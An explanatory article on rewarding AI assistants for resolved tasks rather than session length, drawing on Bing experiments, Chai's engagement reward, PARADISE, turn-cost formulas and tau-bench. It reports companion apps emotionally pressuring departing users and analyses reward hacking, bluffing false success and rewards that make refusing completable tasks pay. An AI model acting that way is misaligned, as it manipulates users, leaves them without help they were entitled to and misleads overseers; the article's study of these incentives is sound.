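# Rewarding assistants for resolved tasks instead of longer sessions

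## Why session length cannot tell a solved task from an unsolved one

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that reply to people's requests and increasingly act for them, for instance by booking an appointment or editing a file. The companies that run them record how long each person stayed, how many messages they sent, whether they pressed a thumbs-up button, and whether they came back the next day. Developers can use these records to shape how the next version of the model behaves, and the records cost far less than paying annotators to judge replies. But most of them measure activity, and a person may be active because the assistant is helping or because it keeps failing.

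A *task* is one thing the user wants done or answered. A *session* is a continuous stretch of use by one person, measured in minutes, messages or *turns*, where a turn is one user message plus the assistant's reply. A user may finish several tasks in one session or spread a single tax return over a week of sessions. A task is *resolved* when it is actually done, whether or not anyone says so. Developers rarely observe resolution directly, so they measure a *proxy* in its place. A *false accept* occurs when a proxy counts an unresolved task as resolved.

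### How usage data reaches the model

In one method, the developer scores each reply in stored conversations by what the user did next, and trains a second model to predict that score from the text. This *reward model* can grade replies that no user has seen. The developer can have the assistant draft several replies and show only the one with the highest grade, or can run reinforcement learning, which adjusts the assistant's internal weights to make highly graded replies more probable. This adjustment changes the assistant's *policy*, meaning which reply or action it chooses in each situation.

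A developer can also run reinforcement learning on live traffic. The model answers real users, and the system computes a reward from their reactions and uses it to update the model's weights. A flaw in the reward can compound, because each version of the model generates the conversations on which the next version trains.

In an A/B test, the developer splits users at random between two versions of the assistant, compares a metric across the two groups and releases the version that did better. A company that repeats this fifty times has selected its assistant for that metric fifty times, even if it never used the metric as a reward in training.

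Training pushes the policy towards whatever the developer measures. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing what the developer wanted the reward to encourage. The model doesn't have to intend this. If replies that end with a question keep people typing, and more typing raises the score, training will make such replies more common.

### Four invented sessions

Suppose an assistant handles the following on one afternoon.

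An accountant asks how to stop a spreadsheet from turning product codes into dates. The assistant explains the setting, the accountant asks about cells that have already changed, and the second reply fixes those too. In another session of two exchanges, a traveller asks whether a particular train ticket qualifies for a refund. The assistant gives general advice about refunds. The traveller rephrases the question, gets the same advice, closes the window and phones the railway.

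A teacher spends an hour producing a lesson plan, quiz, answer key and letter to parents, and uses all of them. A student also spends an hour trying one suggestion after another to connect a printer, then gives up.

| Session | Turns | Tasks | Turns per task | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Refund | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Teaching | 14 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Printer | 14 | 1 | 14 | 0 |

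A developer who treats long sessions as good accepts the printer session and marks down the spreadsheet session. A developer who favors short sessions, for example by penalizing the assistant for every turn, makes different mistakes. The refund session then looks as good as the spreadsheet session, and the teacher's hour looks like a failure. No cut-off between the two lengths helps, because one session of each length succeeded and one failed.

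Turns per session equal tasks per session multiplied by turns per task, so the total alone doesn't show how many tasks a session contained. The teacher's fourteen turns are 4 × 3.5 and the student's are 1 × 14, so a developer who could count tasks could tell those two sessions apart. Counting tasks wouldn't distinguish the two short sessions, the spreadsheet and the refund, because they match in every column except the last. To fill in that column, the developer has to observe something about the result.

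### The Bing bug

People who run search engines faced this problem well before people who run chatbots did. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Bing in which a bug gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Query share and revenue were top-level goals for Bing's executives, so the version with the bug looked better on the measures the organisation cared about most.

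People who did not find their answer searched again. They also clicked on more advertisements, because the ordinary results were so bad that the advertisements became relatively more relevant. Kohavi and colleagues remarked that if these short-term measurements tracked the long-term goals, Microsoft would degrade its search quality on purpose. They expected the gains to be temporary, much as a shop can raise its prices and earn more until its customers leave for a competitor.

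To find a better criterion they split the monthly number of distinct queries into factors:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session here begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The number of users cannot be used to judge an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people see each version. Queries per session is ambiguous, because more queries may mean that people need more attempts to finish a task, and fewer may mean that they gave up. The Microsoft team wanted this number as low as possible, provided the task was completed, but the query log does not record whether it was. They therefore chose sessions per user as the key metric to increase, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often. They would have used tasks per user instead if they had been able to identify tasks reliably.

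The same paper gives some support for this reasoning, because it shows that a bad experience can affect what people do long afterwards. In another Bing experiment, a bug gave users a very bad experience, and three months later the affected groups had still not fully returned to their earlier levels. However, sessions per user is an awkward metric. For most metrics, running an experiment for longer narrows the uncertainty around the measured effect. For sessions per user it hardly does, because the spread between users grows faster than the average over time, and the only remedy is to put more users into the experiment each day. *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter from a later textbook on such experiments, describes Bing as weighing revenue against several measures of user experience, including sessions per user.

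The metric has a further weakness when applied to assistants, because a task may span several sessions. A student who returns the next morning with the same printer problem adds a session, and the metric counts this as a sign of satisfaction.

### Chai's reward for continued conversation

Bing's engineers worked out why they should not optimise for volume. A decade later, the company behind Chai, an app where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters, trained a reward model to increase volume. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and starts from the view that a social chatbot should above all engage and entertain. To label individual replies without paying annotators, the team used what users did next.

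The main label depends on how many more messages the user sent after a reply. In a conversation with *N* replies from the chatbot, reply number *i* gets a 1 if the user sent at least *K* more messages after it, that is, if *N* − *i* ≥ *K*, and a 0 otherwise, where *K* is a chosen cut-off. With *K* = 1, every reply counts as engaging except the last, which the user didn't answer. The researchers trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model by the standards of 2023, to predict the label from the reply and the recent conversation.

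They did not use the reward model to update the chatbot's weights. Instead, the chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels and other literature, generated four candidate replies to each user message, and the system displayed the one the reward model scored highest. In future work, they planned to update the chatbot by reinforcement learning and to feed new conversations back into both models in a loop.

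With 12 million training examples, this selection step lengthened conversations by about 51% compared with the same chatbot without a reward model. Each tenfold increase in training examples added roughly 11 percentage points to the gain. Conversation length also depended on factors unrelated to what the chatbot wrote. Adding a one-second delay before each reply shortened conversations by 3%.

In a thirty-day test with new users, Chai compared the continuation label with one that marked a reply as bad if the user pressed the button to regenerate it. The reward model that predicted continuation lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention, the share of users active on the thirtieth day, by 12.1%. The one that predicted whether users would let the reply stand lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%. A label that required both conditions lengthened conversations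 by 16.8% and raised retention by 30.3%. So even in a product with hardly any tasks to resolve, the reward that produced the longest conversations raised retention the least. The exact gap may not be reliable, because the margins on the retention figures are about 4.5 points each, the company was measuring its own product, and the manuscript still has an "X" in place of some of its numbers.

Chai's label has a rationale for entertainment, and Chai never claimed to measure completed tasks. But in an assistant that people use to get things done, the label can give the reward model identical labels for success and failure. With *K* = 1, the spreadsheet and refund sessions each yield one positive label and one negative, and the teaching and printer sessions each yield thirteen positives and one negative. When people leave as soon as they have what they need, the reply that finished the job is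 the last one, so it is labeled negative, while thirteen failed suggestions about the printer are labeled positive.

### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

A company that profits from longer sessions has the most to gain when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined that moment in six companion apps. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the user's side of a short chat. After four exchanges, they sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

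In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies pressed the user to stay. Some suggested that the user was leaving too early, others hinted at something the user would miss or pleaded that the companion needed them, and some role-played physically holding the user back. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no such replies, and including it lowers the average to about 31%. Because a model played the departing user, the audit measures how the apps respond to a goodbye but doesn't establish how often actual users meet this pressure.

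The researchers then tested whether the pressure works. They had 1,161 adults chat for fifteen minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye as instructed. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. After the neutral farewell, they stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent an average of 0.23 messages. When the companion wrote that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The average stay after each of the other four manipulative messages was between 42 and 63 seconds.

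Curiosity accounted for the extra messages in the "one more thing" condition, and anger contributed in all five conditions, mostly through short, irritated answers. Enjoyment did not account for them. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing, and found that 75% of those people had restated that they wanted to leave. When sessions are scored by their number of turns, each of these messages raises the score.

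Users do not always say they would quit an app that uses such tactics. De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people an exchange from an imaginary app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the reply that role-played restraint scored 74, against 46 for a neutral farewell. The "one more thing" reply, which had prolonged chats the most, scored 43, statistically no different from neutral. If stated intentions are any guide to behaviour, a company that tracks return visits could miss the problem too.

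It is unclear why the apps respond this way. Training on session length could produce these replies, but so could instructions written into a character or patterns in the fiction a model learned from. Chai had published a reward for longer conversations two years earlier, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used pressure at all, which is evidence against explaining the behaviour simply by the reward.

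### What developers say they optimise

The makers of general-purpose assistants reject time spent as a goal, at least in public. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company cares less about time or clicks than about whether users leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The post also announces reminders to take breaks during long sessions and says that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which the company regards as evidence of usefulness.

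OpenAI repeated the position in January 2026, when it announced that it would test advertisements in the free and cheapest versions of ChatGPT. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and adds that advertisements do not influence answers. But OpenAI planned to place the advertisements below the answers, so an extra answer can create an extra place to show one. This resembles the arrangement under which worse results earned Bing more money. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that the pilot had not affected consumer trust metrics and that users dismissed few of the advertisements. Neither finding shows whether people needed more turns to get what they wanted.

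Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic decided against advertising in its assistant, Claude, and publicised the decision with a campaign that Carroll (2026) described. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that advertisements would create an incentive to maximise time spent and return visits, neither of which is necessarily aligned with being helpful. It adds that the most useful interaction might be a short one that resolves the request without prompting further conversation. The two companies agree about time spent, but OpenAI treats return visits as a sign of value, while Anthropic lists them among the engagement metrics it distrusts. The Bing experience gives OpenAI's reading some support, although people may also return out of habit or because an earlier answer did not work.

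These statements describe aims, not how models are trained. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) presents a usage dashboard and optional quiet hours. Like break reminders, these features give users some control over their own time but don't change the model's reward.

OpenAI was more specific about the signals that do shape a model when it explained an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o that it had withdrawn in spring 2025. Training for that update included an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before a release, the company also ran small A/B tests and compared versions on those clicks, on users' preferences between two replies shown side by side, and on "usage patterns", which could include session length, return visits or both. A company that chooses not to train on time spent can still select for it unintentionally if the versions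 that win its A/B tests are the ones people use for longer. None of the disclosed signals directly measures whether people did what they came to do. Clicks and preferences record what users thought of a reply, often before they had tried its advice.

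## Writing the objective: what counts as a task and what a turn costs

Even a developer who could see whether each task was resolved would still have to decide, before training on that record, where one task ends and the next begins, and how much a slow success is worth compared with a fast one. Both decisions go into the *objective*, the formula that turns a stretch of use into the number that training is meant to raise.

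### Dividing use into tasks

A workable rule is to start a new task whenever the user asks for something that could succeed or fail separately from what came before. The teacher's letter to parents could be bad without affecting the quiz, so the two are separate tasks. The answer key is harder to classify because it is useless if the quiz is, and two careful annotators could disagree about whether it is a separate task.

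If the developer gives one point per resolved task, the assistant can earn more by generating tasks. It might finish the quiz and then push a vocabulary list on a teacher who doesn't want one, which brings back the engagement incentive in another form. Averaging over tasks removes the gain from volume, but an assistant that has failed at its only task can still raise its average from 0 to 50% by getting the user to accept one easy extra task. Counting only the tasks that users raise themselves blocks the simplest version of both tricks.

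The developer must also decide which turns count toward the cost of which task. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997), a framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems, describes a task as a list of facts that the caller and the system must exchange. For a train enquiry, these are the departure city, the arrival city, the part of the day and the departure time. An annotator tags each utterance with the facts it bears on, and the cost of an utterance that bears on several facts is split equally among them. If a caller corrects the departure city and asks for an evening train in one utterance, each of those two facts carries half the cost. A greeting serves the whole call, so all four facts share its cost.

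The same bookkeeping would work for the teacher, whose remark about the pupils' age helps with the plan, the quiz and the letter. But the train enquiry has four known facts. The developer of a general assistant has to infer the list of tasks from the conversation, and a mistake in that list changes the reward.

A task may also outlast a session. Suppose the student with the printer gives up after fourteen turns, then returns the next morning and gets it working in three. If the system treats the sessions separately, it records a failure and a quick success instead of one slow success. To join them, it has to recognise that both concern the same fault and keep the first record open for a while in case the student returns. A longer wait captures more returns but delays the training signal, and waiting doesn't help if the student asks a friend instead of coming back.

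Goals can change as well. Someone who asks which laptop to buy may learn that a new battery would fix the old one and decide not to buy a laptop. The developer can then close the laptop task without a score and open one for the battery. The traveller with the refund question might, after two useless answers, ask for the railway's phone number. If the developer scores only the last request, this conversation counts as a success, and training will favour an assistant that wears people down until they ask for something easy. So the developer has to keep a record of the original request, along with a judgement of whether the user no longer needed it or the assistant failed to deliver it.

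### Uses with no end state

If a pupil asks for help with an equation, an assistant can meet the request in one turn by stating the solution, but the pupil may learn nothing. A reward for resolution favours this reply, and a reward for fast resolution favours it more. Tutoring is meant to help the pupil solve the next equation alone, so a better label would come from how the pupil does on a later exercise without help.

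Open-ended exploration doesn't allow even that later check. Someone exploring ideas for a novel has no result to verify, and a reward for finishing would push the assistant to settle on an idea too early. Someone who wants company wants the conversation itself. A penalty for each turn would make the assistant curt, but a reward for each turn would bring back Chai's incentive to prolong the conversation.

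The simplest policy is to leave idle chat out of the resolution reward and judge those replies on other grounds, such as accuracy. The developer then needs a way to sort conversations that keeps failed tasks from passing as idle chat, since the assistant would otherwise escape the penalty for failing them.

Another option is to score progress instead of completion. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2026) does this for role-played social scenes such as negotiations. A language model rates from 0 to 10 how close a speaker is to a private goal, before and after each utterance. The reward depends on the change relative to how much room was left. A rise from 6 to 8 covers half the remaining distance, while a rise from 2 to 4 covers a quarter. The method then maps the result onto a scale from 0 to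 1, on which no progress earns 0.5. This is harmless there because the method compares alternative replies at the same point in a dialogue, so the constant cancels. But a developer who added up the scores over a conversation would give half a point for every empty turn.

With this reward and a separate planning step, a small model exceeded GPT-4o's average goal completion by 7.32%. Wang and colleagues also found that the judging model gave different scores to nearly identical dialogue. So when several candidate replies get nearly the same score, their system ignores the scores and rewards replies for following the planned strategy. Someone still has to write down the goal in advance, so the method suits negotiation better than companionship.

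### From PARADISE to a price per turn

For tasks that do have an end state, Walker and colleagues combined success and cost in one formula:

performance = α · N(κ) − Σ *w*ᵢ · N(*c*ᵢ)

Here κ measures how often the caller and the system exchanged the right facts, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Each *c*ᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. N converts each quantity into standard deviations from its average, so that the formula can add seconds to utterances. The evaluator asks callers how satisfied they were and uses regression to find the weights α and *w*ᵢ that best predict their answers.

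The paper illustrates the method with invented data for sixteen callers and two train-timetable systems. System A confirms each detail explicitly, while System B includes the confirmation in its next question.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success (κ) | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances per call | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Repair utterances per call | 27 | 10.1 |
| User satisfaction | 2 | 3.5 |
| Performance | −0.44 | 0.44 |

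System B conveys fewer facts correctly but gets the higher score, although the difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance. The regression gave success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. It dropped the total number of utterances, which was so closely correlated with repairs that it added little. The formula therefore penalizes misunderstandings rather than length itself. But its weights are only as reliable as the satisfaction ratings used to estimate them, and a caller who does not yet know that the departure time is wrong cannot give the call a lower rating for that error.

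Walker and colleagues warned against reusing weights from one system or task in another. They also noted that their success measure scores finding a slow local train the same as finding an express, even though the better train may take a longer dialogue to find. According to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review of evaluation methods, PARADISE is now used much less in practice because modern chatbots are too complex for it.

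The framework began as a way to compare finished systems. In a follow-up with two case studies, *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE*, Walker and colleagues proposed feeding the performance score back to the system so it could learn from experience. With that feedback, an error in the weights could affect the system's behaviour as well as its evaluation.

Researchers who train dialogue systems by reinforcement learning have often skipped the regression and used a convention: a fixed bonus for success, minus one point per turn. If the bonus is 20 points, dividing everything by 20 gives

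R = S − λT

where S is 1 for a resolved task and 0 otherwise, T is the number of turns, and λ, the price of a turn, is 0.05.

Suppose an assistant can follow either a thorough policy that always takes 8 turns and succeeds 90% of the time, or a quick exit that takes 2 turns and succeeds 30% of the time. With a bonus of 20, the thorough policy averages 18 − 8 = 10 points and the quick exit averages 6 − 2 = 4. With a bonus of 10, both average 1 point, and with any smaller bonus the quick exit scores higher. The table compares this objective with three alternatives.

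| Objective | Thorough policy | Quick exit | Quick exit wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| S − λT, with λ = 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 | λ is above 0.10 |
| S(1 − λT), with λ = 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.27 | λ is above 0.091 |
| γᵀ·S, with γ = 0.9 | 0.387 | 0.243 | γ is below about 0.83 |
| S(1 + *b*(1 − T/10)), with *b* = 0.1 | 0.918 | 0.324 | *b* is above 10 |

In the first row, λ is how much success the developer would give up to save one turn. The thorough policy gains 60 percentage points of success for 6 extra turns, or 10 points per turn, so it loses when λ is above 0.1. At λ = 0.15 it scores −0.3, which is worse than not answering at all.

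The second objective subtracts the penalty for turns only when the task succeeds. A failure scores 0 whether it took two turns or fourteen, so wasting an hour of the student's time doesn't lower the score. The thorough policy succeeds more often, so it incurs the penalty more often, and the quick exit overtakes it at a slightly lower penalty per turn than under the first objective. The formula also makes failure the better outcome for the assistant on long tasks, because at λ = 0.05 a success after more than 20 turns has a negative score.

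The third row is *discounting*, a standard reinforcement learning method that multiplies the value of a success by γ for every turn it takes. The score then depends heavily on whether the developer joins sessions into one task. With γ = 0.9, the student's repaired printer is worth 0.73 if the developer counts only the second morning's 3 turns, and 0.17 if all 17 count. With a flat charge per turn, the two sessions' scores add up to the same total as the joined task's, although scoring them separately still counts the first session as a failure.

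The last objective gives successful conversations a small bonus for speed. The bonus is largest for short conversations and falls to zero at the tenth turn. The developer should keep it at zero after that, so that longer successes lose nothing further. Because the multiplier never exceeds 1.1, a fast policy can't outscore one with a much higher success rate, but it can outscore one with a slightly higher rate. For example, a policy that succeeds 83% of the time in one turn scores 0.905, while one that succeeds 90% of the time in ten turns scores 0.900. A developer who finds that trade unacceptable can make *b* smaller.

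The objective can also penalize tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, instead of turns. CollabLLM, which trains assistants with simulated users, does this.

### Why a turn cost changes the best policy

Developers often add small rewards along the way, because a single reward at the end gives little guidance about individual replies. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe, in the sense that the policy that was best before remains best afterwards. The developer assigns each state of the conversation a number Φ, called its *potential*. This might be the number of necessary details the assistant has collected so far. Moving from state *s* to state *s*′ then earns an extra reward of

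F = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Suppose there is no discounting (γ = 1) and the potential is zero once the conversation has ended. In the sum of the extra rewards, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving only −Φ(start). Policies that begin from the same state all receive the same extra total, so their ranking cannot change. Klassen (2016) sets out the proof, which also covers discounted rewards, in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

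A turn cost doesn't cancel in this way. It adds −λT, which is −8λ for the thorough policy and −2λ for the quick exit. Setting the potential Φ to −λ times the number of turns so far would not reproduce this cost, because the potential must return to zero at the end, so the final step would add back everything subtracted earlier. An ordinary turn cost is never added back, so it can reverse the ranking. Ng and colleagues also showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that any addition not built from a potential may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment.

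Klassen gives a simple example of a bicycle rider who loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction but doesn't penalise steps back. Riding in circles now earns more than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm met the same problem in 1998 in a more complicated cycling simulation, where the learner rode circles of 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. With a potential, each step back would lose 3 points and circling would earn no bonus. An assistant that earns a point for every helpful-looking step and loses nothing for undoing one can exploit the same loophole.

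A per-turn penalty λ can still be legitimate, because people's time is worth something. A developer may prefer an assistant that stops after eight turns to one that takes thirty more for a one-point gain in success. But λ then represents a preference about outcomes, which the developer has to be able to defend. A developer who only wants faster learning should use potential-based reward shaping instead.

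A turn cost can discourage checking. Walker and colleagues reproduce a dialogue in which a system guides someone through repairing a circuit. The person adds the missing wire in the 18th of 35 messages, and the remaining 17 messages, roughly eight turns, test whether the circuit works. At λ = 0.05, those turns reduce the score by about 0.4, so the system would score higher by stopping once the wire was added, unless the tests raised the chance of a working circuit by about 40 percentage points.

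### Clarifying questions

A clarifying question adds a turn now but may save several later. Suppose one of the thorough policy's eight turns is a question about what the user wants. If the assistant guesses instead, it finishes in 7 turns when the guess is right and 10 when it is wrong, with the same chance of success. If its guesses are right 40% of the time, guessing takes 8.8 turns on average, so asking is better. If they are right 80% of the time, guessing takes 7.6 turns and is better than asking. Both take eight turns on average when two guesses in three are right. A reward based only on the current turn always counts the question as a loss because it leaves out the turns saved later.

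Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, trained a model to make this choice. They took complete requests from users of a commercial assistant and removed information, so they knew what was missing. In one example, a user wants a Japanese restaurant near a certain avenue in Palo Alto for a business dinner, with a private room and a budget of about $120 a head, but types only "Palo Alto Japanese food". A language model plays the user and reveals a detail only if the assistant asks about it. Seven existing models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question first in fewer than 11% of such cases.

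The score for a whole conversation is

R = F1 − λL

where L is the number of questions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines two measures of the final answer: how many of the user's actual requirements it covers, and how much of what it assumes the user really wanted. Since this score arrives only at the end, it can't separate a good question from a bad one asked in the same conversation. The researchers therefore built a map of possible conversations before training. At each point, a stronger model proposed several questions, the simulated user answered them, and the system recorded what the assistant would know next. Two routes that uncovered the same details led to the same point on the map.

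Each question then earns the sum of two rewards. The immediate reward grows with the number of new details the question uncovers, up to a cap, so that one very productive question doesn't hide the differences among the others. The lookahead reward is the average final score over sampled routes that continue from that point. A question that uncovers nothing earns the average lookahead for the point where the assistant asked it, minus λ. Training compares the questions available at the same point and favours those that earn more. This avoids the loophole in the bicycle example, because each detail is rewarded only once and a question that uncovers nothing uses up a turn.

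The base model, Qwen3.5-27B, asked a question first on 1.6% of requests whose purpose was unclear and 2.0% of those that also lacked details. Training raised these shares to 88.4% and 91.2%, and F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.64 and from 0.38 to 0.67. When a request was already complete, the trained model asked only 5.2% of the time, while the base model asked 42.8% of the time if a prompt encouraged questions. Removing the lookahead reward lowered F1 to 0.58 and 0.60 on the two kinds of vague request. Removing the immediate reward lowered it to 0.60 and 0.66 and made the questions less productive. Part of the benefit therefore came from rewarding questions for what they led to, in addition to the details they uncovered.

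These gains probably overstate what real users would see, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because their simulated user willingly answers every relevant question. It also has fixed preferences, whereas a person shopping for a laptop may discover what matters only while talking. Two human annotators agreed that nearly all the vague requests called for a question, but they saw the complete request beside each vague one, which made the missing details easier to notice. F1 measures whether an answer covers the user's requirements, not whether the dinner went well.

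The researchers also note that the reward settings control how often the model asks questions, though the paper does not state its value of λ. If the penalty for asking is too small relative to the penalty for mistakes, the model asks questions to avoid risk. A model from Cursor, the maker of a code editor, did this to avoid risky edits.

### A price on each action

When an assistant works through software, most of its steps are function calls, such as looking up a booking or changing a seat, that the user never sees. *PARL-MT* (Chai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) includes a penalty for each of these steps in the reward. Each action earns credit for using the correct format, making a valid function call and completing the task, minus a penalty λ.

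The penalty λ discourages pointless calls only if it exceeds the format and validity credits combined, since a well-formed but pointless call earns both. If λ is smaller, the assistant gains reward by making more pointless calls, much as the bicycle did by circling. The paper does not report the values of these weights.

PARL-MT also trains the model to summarise its progress and plan ahead before each action. On 50 simulated customer-service conversations, the trained model completed 40% of tasks in an average of 23.3 steps, while the untrained model completed 26% in 27.1. Since the success rate rose, the model had not just learned to end conversations before resolving the task. But this doesn't establish that the penalty shortened the conversations. The summaries could have shortened them by preventing repeated calls, and the reinforcement-learning baseline used the same reward, so no comparison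 isolates the effect of λ.

### What a refusal or a handoff should earn

Sometimes the assistant should reply that it cannot do the task. If the objective rewards only success, an honest refusal scores 0, the same as a failed attempt. If the developer's check sometimes accepts unfinished work, a bluff scores more than 0 on average, so training favours bluffing. The instructions in Chai and colleagues' system allow the model to reply that no suitable function exists or that it needs more information, but their reward formula has no separate term for giving such a reply when appropriate.

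Suppose the developer gives a reward of 0.5 for refusing and, for now, no penalty for turns. The thorough policy earns 0.9 on average, so the assistant should still do the task when it can. The quick exit earns 0.3, so refusing now beats guessing. On an impossible task, refusing is the best option. A refusal reward of 0.95 would be too high, because the assistant could then earn more by refusing tasks that it completes nine times in ten.

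A per-turn penalty, λ, narrows the safe range for the refusal reward. At λ = 0.06, the thorough policy earns 0.42 and the quick exit 0.18, but a one-turn refusal earns 0.44. The assistant now gains by refusing a task it would usually complete, even though λ is well below the 0.10 at which the quick exit would earn more than the thorough policy. The developer therefore has to set the refusal reward and the turn penalty together.

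Rewarding a refusal only when it was correct is safer. In simulated training, the developer can include tasks known to be impossible, or let the model attempt the same task several times and withhold the reward for refusing if any attempt succeeds. In real traffic, the model rarely gets a second attempt, so people would have to review a sample of refusals. Penalizing false claims of success also helps, since it makes them less rewarding without making refusal more attractive than honest work. The developer should report refusals separately from resolved tasks, whatever their reward, because the user still doesn't have what they wanted.

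A handoff to a person differs from a refusal because the task continues. The natural score is 1 if the person resolves the task and 0 if they don't, minus a penalty for using their time. If staff succeed 95% of the time and the developer sets the penalty at 0.4, a handoff scores 0.55 on average. If there is no penalty for extra turns, the assistant should keep a task it would resolve 90% of the time and hand over one it would resolve 30% of the time. With no penalty for staff time, it would hand over both. A company that counts every conversation without a handoff as a success gives the assistant a reason to keep people away from staff who could help them.

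With the turn cost, an immediate handoff scores higher than one after a dozen failed suggestions. But the conversation with the assistant ends before anyone knows whether the problem was solved, so the developer has to link the assistant's record to the staff's to apply any of these scores.

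## Checking the end state in simulated tasks

A reward such as S − λT requires a value for S, which is 1 if the assistant resolved the task and 0 if it didn't. The cleanest way to get this value is to simulate the whole task. The developer writes a task with a known correct result and gives the assistant a working copy of the software it would use in a real job. A language model called a *user simulator* plays the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final database or files with the correct ones. This produces an *outcome label*, a record of success or failure based on the final state rather than on what the customer said.

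### A return at an online shop

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is such a test for customer service, with 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. The assistant can read and change the database only through a fixed set of functions, and it has a policy document that sets out what customers are allowed to do.

In one task, the simulator plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. Her instructions also make her sad, in debt and very brief. The assistant knows none of this until she writes it. A successful conversation could go like this:

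1. The assistant finds Davis's account from her name and postcode and reads her order.
2. It looks up the other pet beds and chairs, and works out that the exchange would save $41.64 and the return $54.04.
3. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the assistant tells her both amounts and asks her to choose.
4. Davis picks the return. The assistant asks her to confirm, then calls the return function with the order number, the bottle and the credit card for the refund.
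5. The simulator ends the conversation, and a program computes the score.

The score is

r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and r_output is 1 if the assistant's messages contain both "54.04" and "41.64". The assistant can word its messages in any way and look up any number of records, but it scores 0 if it exchanges the chair, refunds the wrong card or leaves out either amount.

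Because Davis prefers the bigger saving, only one final database is correct. Yao and colleagues looked for ambiguous instructions by running each shop task more than 40 times and examining the tasks that rarely or never succeeded. Even so, 4 of the 40 failures in one batch came from typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. The check can also pass an assistant that breaks the shop's policy. An assistant that issued the return without asking Davis to confirm would still score 1.

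Customers usually get one attempt, so the benchmark also measures consistency. The researchers run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and compute

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*. This estimates the chance that *k* attempts at the same task would all succeed, and the benchmark averages it over tasks. If an assistant succeeds in six runs out of eight, pass^1 is 0.75, pass^2 is 15/28 or about 0.54, and pass^4 is 15/70 or about 0.21. The similarly named pass@k, common in tests of programming, estimates the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which here would be 0.96 for two attempts. In 2024, GPT-4o completed 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

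### When the customer has to act too

In some support tasks, such as connecting a printer, the customer has to press the buttons. τ-bench cannot represent these tasks because its simulated customers only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telecoms tasks in which the simulated customer has a mock phone with 30 functions, such as switching airplane mode on or off. The assistant controls the company's records but has to talk the customer through any steps on the device.

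Each fault has three kinds of function. An initialisation function creates the fault, for example by switching airplane mode on. A solution function removes it, and an assertion function tests the result, for example by checking whether the phone has service. Barres and colleagues combined 15 groups of faults into 2,285 tasks and used 114 of them. A program confirmed that each task passes its assertions only after the full solution has been applied. The assertions test the phone itself, so the assistant fails if it gives the right instruction but the customer carries it out wrongly.

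GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecoms tasks, compared with 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks. Much of the difficulty lay in guiding someone else to operate the phone. When the researchers let the assistant operate it directly, GPT-4.1's success rate rose by 18 percentage points and that of o4-mini, another OpenAI model, rose by 25 points.

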